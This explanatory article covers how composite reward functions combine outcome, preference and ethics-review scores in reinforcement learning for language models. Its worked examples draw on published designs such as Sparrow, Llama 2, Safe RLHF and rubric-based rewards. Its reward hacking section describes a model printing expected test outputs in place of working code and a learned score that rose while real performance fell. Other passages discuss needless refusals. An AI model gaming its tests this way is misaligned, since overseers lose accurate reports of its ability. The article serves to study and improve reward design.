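# Composite reward functions for reinforcement learning from human and ethics-review feedback

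## What a composite reward is and how it trains a model

A composite reward is a single training score that developers compute from several separate scores. They use it in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and error. Reinforcement learning needs one number for each attempt, but one number rarely measures everything people want from a system. For a medical assistant, developers might separately score whether it reaches the right diagnosis, whether patients find its answers usable, and whether an ethics reviewer objects to how it handles consent, then combine the scores.

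Each separate score is called a component, and the rule for combining the components is called the aggregation. The usual rule is a weighted sum, or linear scalarisation, which multiplies each component by a number, its weight, and adds the results. Developers use the weights to express priorities, and often set them differently for medicine, driving, education or general chat. The trained model may or may not behave according to those priorities, and the evidence on this comes from published designs, panel and simulation studies, theorems, studies of people setting weights, training experiments and reports on deployed systems.

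### Policy, reward and update

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook, starts with the example of a thermostat that has to keep a room at 70°F. The thermostat's policy is its rule for switching the heater on or off at a given temperature. Its reward is 1 when the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. At first the policy is close to random and the temperature swings wildly. After each trial, an update makes the actions that brought more reward more likely, and over many trials the policy settles on heating the room when it is cold.

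With a language model, the situation is a prompt, the action is the whole response, and the policy is the model itself, which assigns a probability to every possible response. Lambert explains that the prompts come from a fixed dataset and that the reward usually applies to the complete response. If a 500-word answer gets a reward of 0.81, that number doesn't show which sentences raised or lowered it. Training also starts from a model that is already capable, whereas the thermostat learned from scratch.

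The update has a simple core. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, a survey, write the main training methods in one common form:

change in the model ∝ average of [ coefficient × ∇ log π(y | x) ]

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives response y to prompt x, and ∇ log π(y | x) is the direction in which to change the model's parameters to make that response more likely. The coefficient scales the change, and a negative coefficient makes the response less likely. The reward affects the update only through this coefficient, so in the standard setup the model receives one number per response, however many components the developer measures.

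### The three kinds of component

An outcome measure scores the result of what the model did. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes two examples: a rule compares the model's final answer to a mathematics problem with the known answer, and a compiler runs the model's code against test cases. For an early version of the model, the developers used a very simple composite reward, adding this accuracy score to a score for putting the reasoning inside the required tags, with equal weight on both.

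Many qualities have no answer key. For these, developers train a preference model, which predicts which of two responses people would prefer. People compare pairs of responses, and the preference model learns to give each response a score s such that the scores account for the choices. The standard link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

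If the two scores are equal, the predicted chance is 50 per cent. A lead of 1 gives 73 per cent and a lead of 3 gives 95 per cent. Training adjusts the scores to minimise −log P, where P is the predicted chance of the choice people made. When the model gives A a 73 per cent chance, the loss is 0.31 if people chose A and 1.31 if they chose B. The more confident a wrong prediction is, the larger the loss. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) derives the formula from an older theory of choice, in which a person perceives each option's value plus random noise and picks whichever looks larger. The formula follows when the noise terms are independent and have a standard Gumbel distribution.

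The formula uses only the differences between scores, as Lambert points out, so adding 100 to every score changes no prediction. A preference score of 0.8 therefore means nothing in a composite until someone fixes a scale for it. The formula also treats disagreement as noise. If 60 per cent of judges favour A, the fitted gap is about 0.4, whether the judges split on principle or were all wavering. That distinction may not matter much for a question of taste, but it can be the main fact about the judges on a moral question.

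The last kind of component is an ethics-review score, a number based on the judgement of an ethics board, an expert panel or a stand-in for either. No published system appears to train directly on a formal ethics board's scores. Developers have instead used criteria that experts write in advance, ethical judgements from ordinary annotators, and simulated moral feedback.

In *The Ethical Decision Head*, Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026) used annotators' judgements for a simulated self-driving car that must keep its course or swerve left or right when a collision is unavoidable. They asked two people which of two manoeuvres was more ethically appropriate and fitted a Bradley-Terry model to the answers. An ethics component can therefore be mathematically identical to a preference component, and the difference is who judges and what question they answer. The two judges came from a college population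 and were chosen because they had no training in ethical theory, so their score represents lay moral intuition and is very different from a board's review.

### The weighted sum, worked through

With an outcome measure r₁, a preference score r₂ and an ethics-review score r₃, the composite reward is

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + w₃r₃

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the chipmaker NVIDIA, describes weights of this kind as a common way to encode priorities. Developers set the weights in different ways. In *Mathematical Framework for Custom Reward Functions in Job Application Evaluation* (2025), the developers scored a model on four criteria and used trial and error to find the weights, which were between 0 and 1 and summed to 1. Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, instead ask people to state preferences and fit the weights to the answers.

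Suppose a model gives two answers to the same medical question, each scored from 0 to 1. Answer A is accurate and well liked but ethically poor: 0.9 on outcome, 0.8 on preference, 0.3 on ethics. Answer B is less accurate and ethically careful: 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9. A developer who cares mostly about outcomes sets the weights at 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1:

- A: 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.81
- B: 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.66

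Training will favour A. Another developer puts half the weight on ethics, with 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5:

- A: 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.58
- B: 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.77

Now training will favour B, even though the answers haven't changed. If the preference weight stays at 0.2 and the other two weights share the remaining 0.8, the order flips when the ethics weight passes about 0.29. For this pair of answers, choosing between 0.25 and 0.30 is a moral decision, though a developer may not think of it as one.

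The first set of weights also shows compensation, in which high scores on some components make up for failure on another. Answer A wins comfortably despite an ethics score of 0.3. A weighted sum always allows this, so some designs add a gate or a veto to prevent it.

The arithmetic so far assumes that all three scores run from 0 to 1. Suppose the ethics reviewers mark out of 10 instead, so that A gets 3 and B gets 9, and the outcome-minded developer keeps the weights at 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A's reward is now 0.54 + 0.24 + 0.3 = 1.08, and B's is 0.36 + 0.21 + 0.9 = 1.47. B now gets the higher reward, even though the same weights favoured A before. The developer could still truthfully report an ethics weight of 0.1, but readers would learn almost nothing from it without knowing the scales of the scores.

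The spread of a component's scores matters as much as their units. If nearly every answer scores between 0.88 and 0.92 on ethics, differences in those scores can change the total by only 0.02 at a weight of 0.5, while an outcome measure that runs from 0 to 1 can change it by 0.3 at a weight of 0.3. Multiplying a component's weight by the standard deviation of its scores, the usual measure of spread, gives a rough guide to its real influence.

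Normalisation means rescaling components so that their units and spread are comparable. Lambert uses the word only for rescaling scores to the range from 0 to 1, and calls the stronger step of giving them a mean of zero and equal variance "whitening". The broader definition given here covers both.

The self-driving study rescaled only part of its composite reward. Mbrice and colleagues gave a basic safety score a weight of 0.3 and the learned ethical preference a weight of 0.7. Before mixing them, they rescaled the learned score by its standard deviation and cut it off at −3 and 3, so it could add or subtract at most 2.1. They also built an optional rule-based term, off by default, which in its Kantian version deducted 100 for swerving into a pedestrian. If that term were switched on at a weight of 1, the deduction would be so large that the learned score would hardly matter in such a case.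 The researchers intended the deduction to work as a veto, but a developer who mixes scales carelessly can create the same effect by accident.

### The KL penalty

Developers rarely maximise the composite on its own. They also subtract a KL penalty, a deduction that grows as the trained model's outputs move away from those of its starting version. The full objective is

maximise: average of R − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

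where π is the model in training, π_ref is the starting version and β sets the strength of the penalty. KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the average of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) over the responses the trained model gives. If the trained model gives answer A with a probability of 10 per cent and the starting version gave it with 1 per cent, the logarithm is 2.3. At β = 0.04 the deduction for that answer is 0.09, which takes A's reward from 0.81 to about 0.72. A larger β, Lambert explains, keeps the model closer to where it began, and a smaller one gives it more freedom to chase reward.

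Zeng and colleagues give the exact solution of this objective. The ideal policy gives each response a probability proportional to

π_ref(y | x) × e^(R/β)

Suppose answers A and B have rewards of 0.81 and 0.66, and the starting model was equally likely to give either. The ideal policy makes A about 1.3 times as likely as B at β = 0.5, 4.5 times as likely at β = 0.1, and more than three million times as likely at β = 0.01. A modest lead in the composite can therefore produce a mild tendency or a near certainty, depending on β, so a description of the design is incomplete if it gives the weights without β. Doubling all three weights has the same effect on this objective as halving β.

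Published coefficients for the KL penalty vary widely. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) used 0.04, and *DeepSeek-R1*, a later paper from the same company, used 0.001. *DeepSeek-R1* also replaced the reference model with the latest version every 400 steps, so the penalty measured distance from a recent snapshot and the model could move further from its starting point over a long run.

### From rewards to advantages

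A reward of 0.81 is hard to interpret alone. If every other response to the prompt scored 0.9, training should discourage this one. Training methods therefore convert rewards into advantages, which measure how much better or worse a response scored than a baseline. The older method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), gets its baseline from a second network, typically about as large as the model. *DeepSeekMath* introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which uses fewer computing resources because it replaces the second network with a comparison among several responses to the same prompt.

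advantage = (R − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Adding two weaker answers, C and D, to the medical example makes a group of four responses. Both sets of weights give the group a mean reward of 0.60. The sample standard deviation, which divides by one less than the number of responses, is 0.171 under the first set and 0.118 under the second.

| Response | Outcome | Preference | Ethics | R with weights 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | Advantage | R with weights 0.3, 0.2, 0.5 | Advantage |
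|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.81 | +1.22 | 0.58 | −0.17 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.66 | +0.35 | 0.77 | +1.44 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.51 | −0.52 | 0.55 | −0.42 |
| D | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.42 | −1.05 | 0.50 | −0.85 |

Under the first set of weights, training reinforces A most strongly. Under the second, it mildly discourages A, even though A still has the second-highest reward, because B's reward raises the average above A's. The update uses the advantage as its coefficient and caps how much one update can gain from shifting a response's probability. Doubling all the weights would leave every advantage in the table unchanged, because the standard deviation would double too. In the plain objective, scaling up the weights has the same effect as lowering β. GRPO keeps the KL penalty outside the advantage calculation, so this equivalence no longer holds and only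 the ratios between the weights matter.

Dividing by the standard deviation gives more weight to prompts on which nearly all attempts get the same score, a side effect that Lambert discusses. Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at a problem, each scored 1 or 0. If half succeed, each success has an advantage of about 0.97. If only one succeeds, its advantage is 3.75. Some researchers drop the division for this reason, but doing so weakens the signal from the hardest problems, where a single success may be the most useful result in the batch.

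Composite rewards pose a further difficulty because GRPO normalises the total reward but not its individual components. *Decomposer* (2026), a paper on turning written music into programs, warns that high-variance components can dominate both the reward and the advantage, even when the developer gave other components substantial weight. This happens in the medical example, where A's advantage drops from +1.22 to −0.27 with ethics marked out of 10 and the first set of weights.

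Liu and colleagues found a second loss of information. Suppose a reward has two pass-or-fail components and one of two responses fails both. If the other response passes one, the advantages are −0.71 and +0.71. If it passes both, the advantages are the same, although the model should learn more from the second case. They propose normalising each component within the group before applying the weights, which doubles the advantages in the second case to −1.41 and +1.41. A final rescaling across the whole batch keeps the numbers in range. For the four medical answers, with the first set of weights, this method gives A about 1.04 and B about 0.29 before the final rescaling, whichever scale the ethics reviewers used. This makes the stated weights meaningful, but if the four answers differ only slightly on ethics, normalising magnifies that difference. Liu and colleagues also report that when one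 objective is much easier than the others, the model often concentrates on it regardless of the weights.

### Proxy reward, true reward and reward hacking

Each score in a composite reward stands for a goal. A passed test stands for working code, and a high preference score stands for an answer that helps the person who asked. The score that training maximises is called the proxy reward, and the goal it is meant to stand for is called the true reward. Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward in a way that lowers the true reward, though theorists use a stricter definition. For example, a coding model might recognise the test cases and print the expected outputs instead of writing a program that would have worked. Training is still working as designed when this happens, because it is raising the score it was set up to maximise.

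*DeepSeek-R1* reports that learned reward models were left out of the training on mathematics, code and logic because they are susceptible to reward hacking in large training runs. The last stage ran for 1,700 steps and used preference-based rewards only in the final 400, because using them for more steps was found to risk the same problem.

*Mathematical Framework for Custom Reward Functions in Job Application Evaluation* argues that a composite reward is harder to hack than a single score because a model that must satisfy several criteria, some of them in conflict, cannot rely on one easy measure. This is partly right, but the paper uses a weighted sum, so gains on the component that is easiest to inflate can offset losses on the rest. The weights also add another proxy, because they represent priorities and may not match them even when every component is sound.

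The true reward is not always obvious. Mbrice and colleagues compared their car's choices with a rulebook for minimising casualties. The car followed the rulebook in only 42.5 per cent of test scenarios, and in about half it chose self-sacrifice, which the two raters had favoured. When the researchers removed the human feedback, agreement with the rulebook rose substantially. They conclude that the model learned the raters' values faithfully. They may be right, but always swerving left would have matched the rulebook in half of the full set of 200 scenarios, so the low figure could also reflect a preference model that learned poorly from little data. If they are right, the car did what the raters favoured, and whether its departures from the rulebook count as reward hacking depends on whose judgement the ethics component was meant to represent.

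## How published systems combine their reward signals

Most published composite rewards start from the weighted sum in the medical example. Later designs mainly address two of its weaknesses: someone has to choose the weights, and a high score on one component can hide a failure on another.

### Weighted sums

InstructGPT, which OpenAI described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), set a pattern that several later systems built on. Its objective has three terms:

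maximise: average of [ r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) ] + γ × average of log π(z)

Here r is the preference score, the second term is the KL penalty, and z is a piece of text from the original model's pretraining data. OpenAI added the last term because early versions got worse at public language tests, including reading comprehension. It set β at 0.02 and γ at 27.8, but the two multiply quantities on different scales, so the values can't be compared.

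Only r scores the quality of the response, so labellers had to trade off helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness themselves, before any score was computed. During training, OpenAI prioritised helpfulness. For the final evaluations, it told labellers to prioritise truthfulness and harmlessness in most cases. They could still favour a much more helpful answer if it was only slightly less truthful or harmless and the task was not a high-stakes one, such as therapy or medical advice. This instruction is an aggregation rule written in prose, with priorities that vary by domain. A developer who leaves the rule to labellers can't change it later without collecting new judgements.

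Sparrow, a dialogue agent from Google's DeepMind, moved part of this judgement out of the preference score. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) gives its reward as

R = preference + (1/n) × (rule₁ + … + rule_n) − (βT + γ × invalid)

DeepMind's reward for Sparrow adds a preference score to the average of the rule scores, then subtracts penalties for length and invalid formatting. The rule scores come from a model that estimates the probability that a response violates a rule, such as the one against giving medical advice. DeepMind trained this model on verdicts from raters who tried to make Sparrow break specific rules. It normalised the preference and rule scores with their running means and standard deviations before adding them. The length penalty is the response's length multiplied by a coefficient much smaller than 1, and the penalty for invalid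 formatting is much larger than 1, but the paper doesn't give either value. Because the rule scores are averaged, each rule in a set of 20 has a weight of 0.05, and every new rule reduces the weight of the others.

DeepMind combined the scores differently when Sparrow chose the best of several draft replies in conversation. It scaled the preference score to between 0 and 1 and multiplied it by the geometric mean of the rule scores. If a draft is certain to follow four rules and has a 1 per cent chance of following a fifth, the ordinary mean of its rule scores is 0.80 and the geometric mean is 0.40. Multiplication makes a serious violation much harder to offset, although a draft with a high enough preference score can still be chosen.

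Training on preference alone made raters favour Sparrow's replies more often but also increased rule violations. Adding the rule scores reduced violations, and they fell furthest when DeepMind also trained on conversations designed to provoke them. For these expert-written rules, DeepMind's researchers drew on the literature about harmful language, and a legal expert helped word those on medical, legal and financial advice. An ethics committee reviewed the study's design and the protection of its raters but didn't score Sparrow's replies.

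*Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023) split the quality score into separate reward models for relevance, factuality and completeness. The completeness model predicted 70.9 per cent of pairwise comparisons correctly, compared with 57.2 per cent for a single overall preference model. A narrower question may be easier to learn. The scores initially traded off against each other during training, possibly because fuller answers tend to include more irrelevant material, but later reached a balance.

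*DeepSeek-R1* replaced learned scores with rules wherever an answer could be checked, and then added a component to fix a side effect. The early model mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, so the developers added a language score:

R_language = words in the target language / all words in the reasoning

The developers tested this component on a smaller model. Language mixing grew steadily worse without it. Adding it kept the language consistent and left mathematics results about the same, but coding results dropped slightly. The developers accepted that drop because people found the output easier to read.

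The final stage of training also used a learned helpfulness score. Unlike the usual preference model, it was trained on comparisons made by another language model, DeepSeek-V3, which compared each pair of responses four times with their order shuffled. The developers kept 66,000 pairs with a clear enough winner. In one run, the score kept rising while the model's results on programming contest problems fell. Wang and colleagues argue that adding learned scores was feasible only because the earlier stages had made the model's reasoning solid.

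Researchers who tried to reproduce DeepSeek-R1 often simplified its reward. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of these attempts, reports that some researchers rewarded accuracy alone, and that a well-designed prompt could be enough for a model to learn the format without a separate format reward.

Other systems changed the size of the format score, which can change how the whole sum behaves. *R1-Searcher* (2025) trained a model to use a search engine. In the first stage, the model earned 0.5 for searching at least once and 0.5 for correct formatting, but nothing for a right answer. In the second stage, the reward was an answer score from 0 to 1, minus 2 for a format error. A perfect answer in the wrong format therefore got −1, which is less than the 0 given to a worthless answer in the right format. The reward was still a sum, but no answer could make up for a format error. Any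 penalty larger than the full range of the other components works as a veto in this way.

### Weights fitted to ranked examples

Choosing weights by hand becomes difficult with twenty or so components. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, a paper from OpenAI, fitted them to examples instead. The total reward is

R_total = R_pref + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_Nφ_N

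where R_pref comes from a preference model trained only on helpfulness. Each φ is a feature of the response, in most cases the probability that a simple statement about it is true, for example that it contains an apology or criticises the user. Another language model estimates these probabilities. The researchers used 20 features for requests that the model should refuse outright, 23 for requests that call for a sympathetic refusal, such as those about self-harm, and 18 for requests that it should answer.

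The fitting starts from a written policy on which requests to refuse and how. For each of about 6,700 prompts, the researchers had a model write four responses of known quality. For a request to refuse, these might be one ideal refusal, two refusals with faults such as a judgmental tone, and one response with the forbidden content. The policy determines their ranking. The researchers then adjusted the weights to minimise a hinge loss over every ranked pair:

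loss = max(0, 1 + R_total(worse response) − R_total(better response))

The loss is zero when the better response scores at least 1 point higher than the worse one. Suppose the preference model gives the ideal refusal 1.5 and the forbidden response 2.0, because the forbidden response is more helpful to the person asking. Without rules, the loss is 1 + 2.0 − 1.5 = 1.5. Adding a feature for forbidden content, with weight w and a value of 0.9 for the forbidden response and 0 for the refusal, changes the loss to 1.5 + 0.9w, which reaches zero when w falls to about −1.67. The right weight therefore depends on the preference model's scores, so a developer who replaces that model should fit the weights again. A fit takes a couple of minutes on a laptop, and about 300 prompts per category gave a low error rate.

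Sparrow used more than 14,000 human-labelled conversations for its rules. Mu and colleagues labelled 518 responses and used them to improve the instructions for the model that estimates the features. The choice of that model matters a great deal, since the largest version judged 94 per cent of the statements correctly and the smallest only 44 per cent.

The researchers compared three versions of a large model, with members of their own team judging the responses without knowing which version wrote them.

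| Training | Responses without unsafe content | Safe requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| With human safety labels | 100% | 84.7% |
| With rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% |

Mu and colleagues prefer the last version because it has the best F1 score, an average that weights the two columns equally. A developer who considers an unsafe answer far worse than a needless refusal could reasonably choose the version with human labels. The test was also fairly small, with 70 prompts that called for a refusal and 283 for an answer.

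In a separate comparison, the researchers set the weights by hand, from 1 for an ideal response down to −1 for one with forbidden content, and then tried weights ten times as large. Hand-set weights generally led to more needless refusals than fitted ones, though fitted weights weren't better on every measure. The larger hand-set weights made the model about as safe as human labels did, with far fewer needless refusals.

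Fitting the weights still requires a value judgement, but that judgement is now made in the policy that ranks the examples. The paper assumes that the relevant stakeholders have already settled this policy. This is probably an improvement, because people can discuss whether one refusal is better than another more easily than whether an apology deserves a weight of 0.7. OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards* confirms that the company has used the method, and The Decoder reports that it has been part of OpenAI's safety systems since GPT-4.

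### Weights that change with the prompt

Fixed weights treat a question about drug doses and a request for a poem alike. ArmoRM, a reward model that *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (2024) introduced, computes new weights for every prompt. Leaving out a final step that corrects for bias, its formula is

R(x, y) = g₁(x) × r₁(x, y) + … + g₁₉(x) × r₁₉(x, y), where the 19 weights g(x) sum to 1

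Each r scores the response on one objective, and a small network computes the weights from the prompt. The developers first fitted the 19 scores by linear regression, then froze the underlying language model and trained the small network for 10,000 steps. Such a network might use the first set of weights from the medical example for a question about doses and the second set for a question about consent, reversing the ranking of answers A and B.

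ArmoRM's gating network only shifts the weights on the reward components, so on any prompt a high score on one component can still make up for a low score on another. It doesn't require one component to reach a set level before another counts. ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, the first benchmark for reward models of this kind. RewardBench tests how well ArmoRM scores existing responses, and a model trained to maximise those scores could still find ways to exploit them.

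Flexible weights are also harder to inspect. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying the internals of reward models, warns that a single summary of ArmoRM's preferences would be misleading because the effective direction varies with the prompt. ArmoRM therefore has no single "safety weight" that its developers could publish, and an auditor would have to collect the weights over many prompts and check whether they change for good reasons.

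### Switches and gates

Another approach is to use only one score at a time. Meta trained separate safety and helpfulness models for its Llama 2 chat models, and *Llama 2* (2023) combines them as follows:

- R = safety score, if the prompt has a safety tag or the safety score is below 0.15
- R = helpfulness score, otherwise

The tags mark prompts that might draw out an unsafe response. On those prompts the reward doesn't depend on helpfulness, so a bare refusal with a safety score of 0.99 earns a higher reward than a safe, useful answer with a score of 0.95. On all other prompts, helpfulness counts only if the safety score is at least 0.15.

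The threshold of 0.15 is a compromise. On Meta's safety test set, 89 per cent of the responses below it were unsafe, but it caught only 55 per cent of all unsafe responses. If an unsafe response to an untagged prompt scored above the threshold, training would reward it for helpfulness alone, so much of the protection depends on tagging the right prompts.

The formula also has an odd consequence. Suppose two responses to an untagged prompt have these scores:

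- Response 1: safety 0.14, helpfulness 0.90. Its reward is 0.14.
- Response 2: safety 0.90, helpfulness 0.05. Its reward is 0.05.

The unsafe response gets the higher reward because the rule compares a safety score with a helpfulness score as though they meant the same thing. A veto would avoid this by fixing the reward of an unsafe response below anything a safe one could get. Meta converted the chosen scores to a common spread before training, mainly for stability and to keep them in proportion to the KL penalty, but this doesn't change their order.

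*DeepSeek-R1* has an overall reward that looks like a sum, but for general prompts it switches between a helpfulness score and a safety score, using a simpler rule than Llama 2's. Each general prompt belongs to either a helpfulness dataset or a safety dataset, and the response gets only the matching score. The developers trained the safety model on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe. It scores the reasoning as well as the answer, while the helpfulness model scores only the final part. The published formula has no equivalent of Llama 2's second condition, so the safety model does not score an unsafe response to a helpfulness prompt.

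### Constraints with a moving weight

*Safe RLHF* (2023) takes a different approach, in which the developer sets a limit on harm and training finds the weight that meets it:

maximise: average of R, subject to: average of C ≤ limit

R is a helpfulness score. C comes from a cost model, which learns from people's comparisons of how harmful responses are. Comparisons alone would leave the model's zero point arbitrary, so it also learns from "safe" and "unsafe" labels to score unsafe responses above zero and safe ones below. A response was labeled safe only if it was acceptable in all 14 categories of harm, so failing in any one category was enough to make it unsafe.

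Labellers agreed more often when they judged helpfulness and safety separately. They agreed 69.0 per cent of the time on helpfulness and 66.5 per cent on safety, compared with 61.7 per cent when they gave one overall preference.

To enforce the limit, the method maximises R − λC, where λ is a Lagrange multiplier. It acts as a weight on harm, but one that changes during training. Each round has four steps:

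1. The model answers a batch of prompts, and the helpfulness and cost models score the answers.
2. The update reinforces answers in proportion to their advantage on R minus λ times their advantage on C. It divides the result by 1 + λ, so that a large multiplier doesn't make the whole update larger.
3. The algorithm takes a moving average of the cost and subtracts the limit. The difference, J, is positive while the model is breaking the limit.
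4. The multiplier changes according to ln λ_new = ln λ_old + α × λ_old × J, where α sets the speed.

The last round of training started with λ at 1, α at 0.04 and the limit at −3. If the average cost is −1, J is 2 and λ rises to 1.08. If the cost stays at −1, λ then rises to 1.18. The growing weight on harm pushes the model towards safer answers. Once the average cost has fallen to −5, J is −2 and λ drops to 1.07, which gives helpfulness more relative weight. Updating the logarithm of λ keeps λ above zero, so the method can never reward harm.

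The researchers compared the moving multiplier with seven fixed weights on harm, from 0.01 to 100. The very low and very high weights improved one quality but worsened the other. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance but still did worse than the moving multiplier, with GPT-4 as the judge. Over three rounds, the share of harmful responses to the researchers' own test prompts fell from 53.1 per cent to 2.5 per cent. This drop can't be attributed to the multiplier alone, because each round also added new human judgements, and the later rounds added prompts from people trying to provoke harmful answers.

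The limit applies to the average cost, so safe responses can offset dangerous ones. For example, nine very safe responses with a cost of −5 and one dangerous response with a cost of 15 average exactly −3, which satisfies the limit. The researchers first wrote the limit as a condition on every response, but replaced it with an average because reinforcement learning could not easily guarantee the stricter version.

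Later work on this family of methods, known as constrained RLHF, tries to strengthen or simplify the constraint. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) criticises the original method for giving no formal guarantee that the trained model meets its limit, and adds a requirement that it do so with high probability. This guarantee can only be as good as the cost model behind it, and the cost models in *Safe RLHF* classified 85 to 96 per cent of responses correctly. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) uses a fixed penalty instead of a multiplier that must be adjusted throughout training, and *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) applies the original update to models that also take images.

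*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) makes the trade-off while the model generates its answer, without changing the model's parameters. In principle, a hospital and a school could then use the same model with different limits. The paper also describes SafeDPO, which uses supervised learning to pursue a similar constraint, and RAD, which constrains the distribution of costs as well as their average. Constraining the distribution more directly addresses the problem of one dangerous response among nine safe ones.

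### Rubrics with an explicit or implicit total

The designs described so far use the same components for every prompt, or at least for every prompt of a given type. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave each medical or science question its own rubric. A language model used a reference answer to write 7 to 20 criteria and labelled each one essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. Another language model, acting as judge, then checked the response against them.

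In the explicit version, the judge decides whether the response meets each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share that it meets:

R = (w₁c₁ + … + w_kc_k) / (w₁ + … + w_k)

Each c is 1 or 0. The researchers set the weights by hand at 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall. Dividing by the total weight makes scores from rubrics of different lengths comparable.

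In a rubric with one criterion of each type, the weights add up to 2.9. A response that misses only the essential criterion scores 1.9 / 2.9, or 0.66. A response that meets the essential criterion and avoids the pitfall but misses the other two gets the same score. If the essential criterion was "tells the patient to call an ambulance", few doctors would call the two responses equally good. The weighted sum gives an essential criterion more weight but doesn't require a response to meet it.

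In the implicit version, the judge reads the response, all the criteria and their labels, and gives one overall score from 1 to 10. Nobody has to choose numerical weights, and the judge can treat failure to meet an essential criterion as decisive in one case and minor in another, but nobody knows exactly how it weighs the criteria. The method resembles the overall verdicts that labellers gave in InstructGPT, except that the judge is a language model guided by a written list of criteria.

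Gunjal and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with each version, and the implicit one did better overall. They describe fixed weights as easier to inspect but brittle and hard to tune. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with marking criteria written by physicians, the implicit version scored up to 31 per cent higher, in relative terms, than a model trained on overall marks without a rubric. On a multiple-choice science test the gain was up to 7 per cent. GPT-4o mini was the judge in both training and the HealthBench evaluation, so part of the HealthBench gain could come from learning to produce answers that this judge scores highly. The multiple-choice result is harder to explain this way.

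A further experiment suggests that the content of the rubric matters more than whether a person wrote it. The researchers trained models on questions from HealthBench, which already has human rubrics, and tested them on 1,000 others. The model trained with human rubrics scored 34.8 per cent. Training with rubrics written by a language model gave 35.9 per cent when that model had a reference answer and 32.0 per cent when it did not. In the main experiments, using one generic rubric for all questions also did worse than using specific ones. Expert knowledge seems to help even when it comes indirectly, from a reference answer that a model turns into criteria.

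### Vetoes before a weighted sum

Lai, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *DOCTOR-R1*, trained a medical agent that questions a patient over several turns before giving a diagnosis. They argue that a weighted sum can average away a catastrophic error, so their reward checks for critical failures first. A language model marks each turn from −5 to 5 on eight dimensions, and the first rule that applies sets the reward:

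1. If safety is below 0, R = −1.0.
2. If reasoning or medical accuracy is below 0, R = −0.75.
3. Otherwise, R = (w₁S₁ + … + w₈S₈) / (5 × (w₁ + … + w₈)).

The weights are 1.0 each for safety, reasoning and medical accuracy, 0.8 for gathering information, 0.7 each for completeness and agreement with expert standards, and 0.5 each for empathy and humility. They add up to 6.2, so dividing the weighted sum by 5 × 6.2 = 31 keeps the result between −1 and 1. At the end of the conversation, the agent gets a separate outcome score of 1 for a correct diagnosis, 0.5 for a partly correct one and 0 for a wrong one.

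Suppose a turn scores 4 on everything except safety, where it scores −1. The weighted sum alone would give it 0.64, a good reward for unsafe advice, but the veto gives it −1.0. The design also avoids the odd ordering in *Llama 2*. A turn that passes the checks scores at least 0 on the three critical dimensions, so even if it scores −5 on all the others, its reward is at least −0.52, which is higher than the reward for any turn that fails.

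The drawback is that the reward changes abruptly at the threshold. In the example, raising the judge's safety score by one point, from −1 to 0, would raise the reward from −1 to 0.67. The judge was a model with only 8 billion parameters. The researchers used the same model as the starting point for the doctor and to play the patient, so all three may share blind spots.

A veto can also shrink the differences in advantage between acceptable responses. Suppose three acceptable responses to the same prompt have rewards of 0.67, 0.60 and 0.55. Under the usual GRPO formula, their advantages are +1.05, −0.11 and −0.94. If a fourth response triggers the veto and gets −1.0, the advantages of the first three become +0.58, +0.49 and +0.43. Training now strongly discourages the unsafe response but only slightly favors the best acceptable response over the worst. This may be the right priority early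 in training, when failures are common.

Lai and colleagues report strong results for a small model, including an overall HealthBench score of 36.3 against 26.4 for a specialised medical model with 70 billion parameters. The evidence for the veto itself is weaker, because removing the entire turn-by-turn reward, which lowered the average on a harder set of cases from 18.7 to 17.4, removed the eight scores along with the vetoes. One passage of the published specification also mentions five dimensions, while the formula and the list of weights have eight.

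### The rules compared

The table sets out the main options.

| Rule | Example | Is compensation possible? | What developers must tune | What remains undisclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Sparrow | Yes | Weights, scales and penalties | The sizes of the length and format penalties |
| Fitted weights | Mu and colleagues | Yes, within the ranking that the weights are fitted to | The policy, the features and the ranked examples | OpenAI's real content policy, since the paper uses a simplified example |
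| Prompt-dependent weights | ArmoRM | Yes, to a degree that varies by prompt | The 19 scores and the network that sets the weights | No fixed list of weights exists to disclose |
| Switch with a gate | *Llama 2* | No, while the safety score is in use | The threshold and the prompt tags | The set of tagged prompts |
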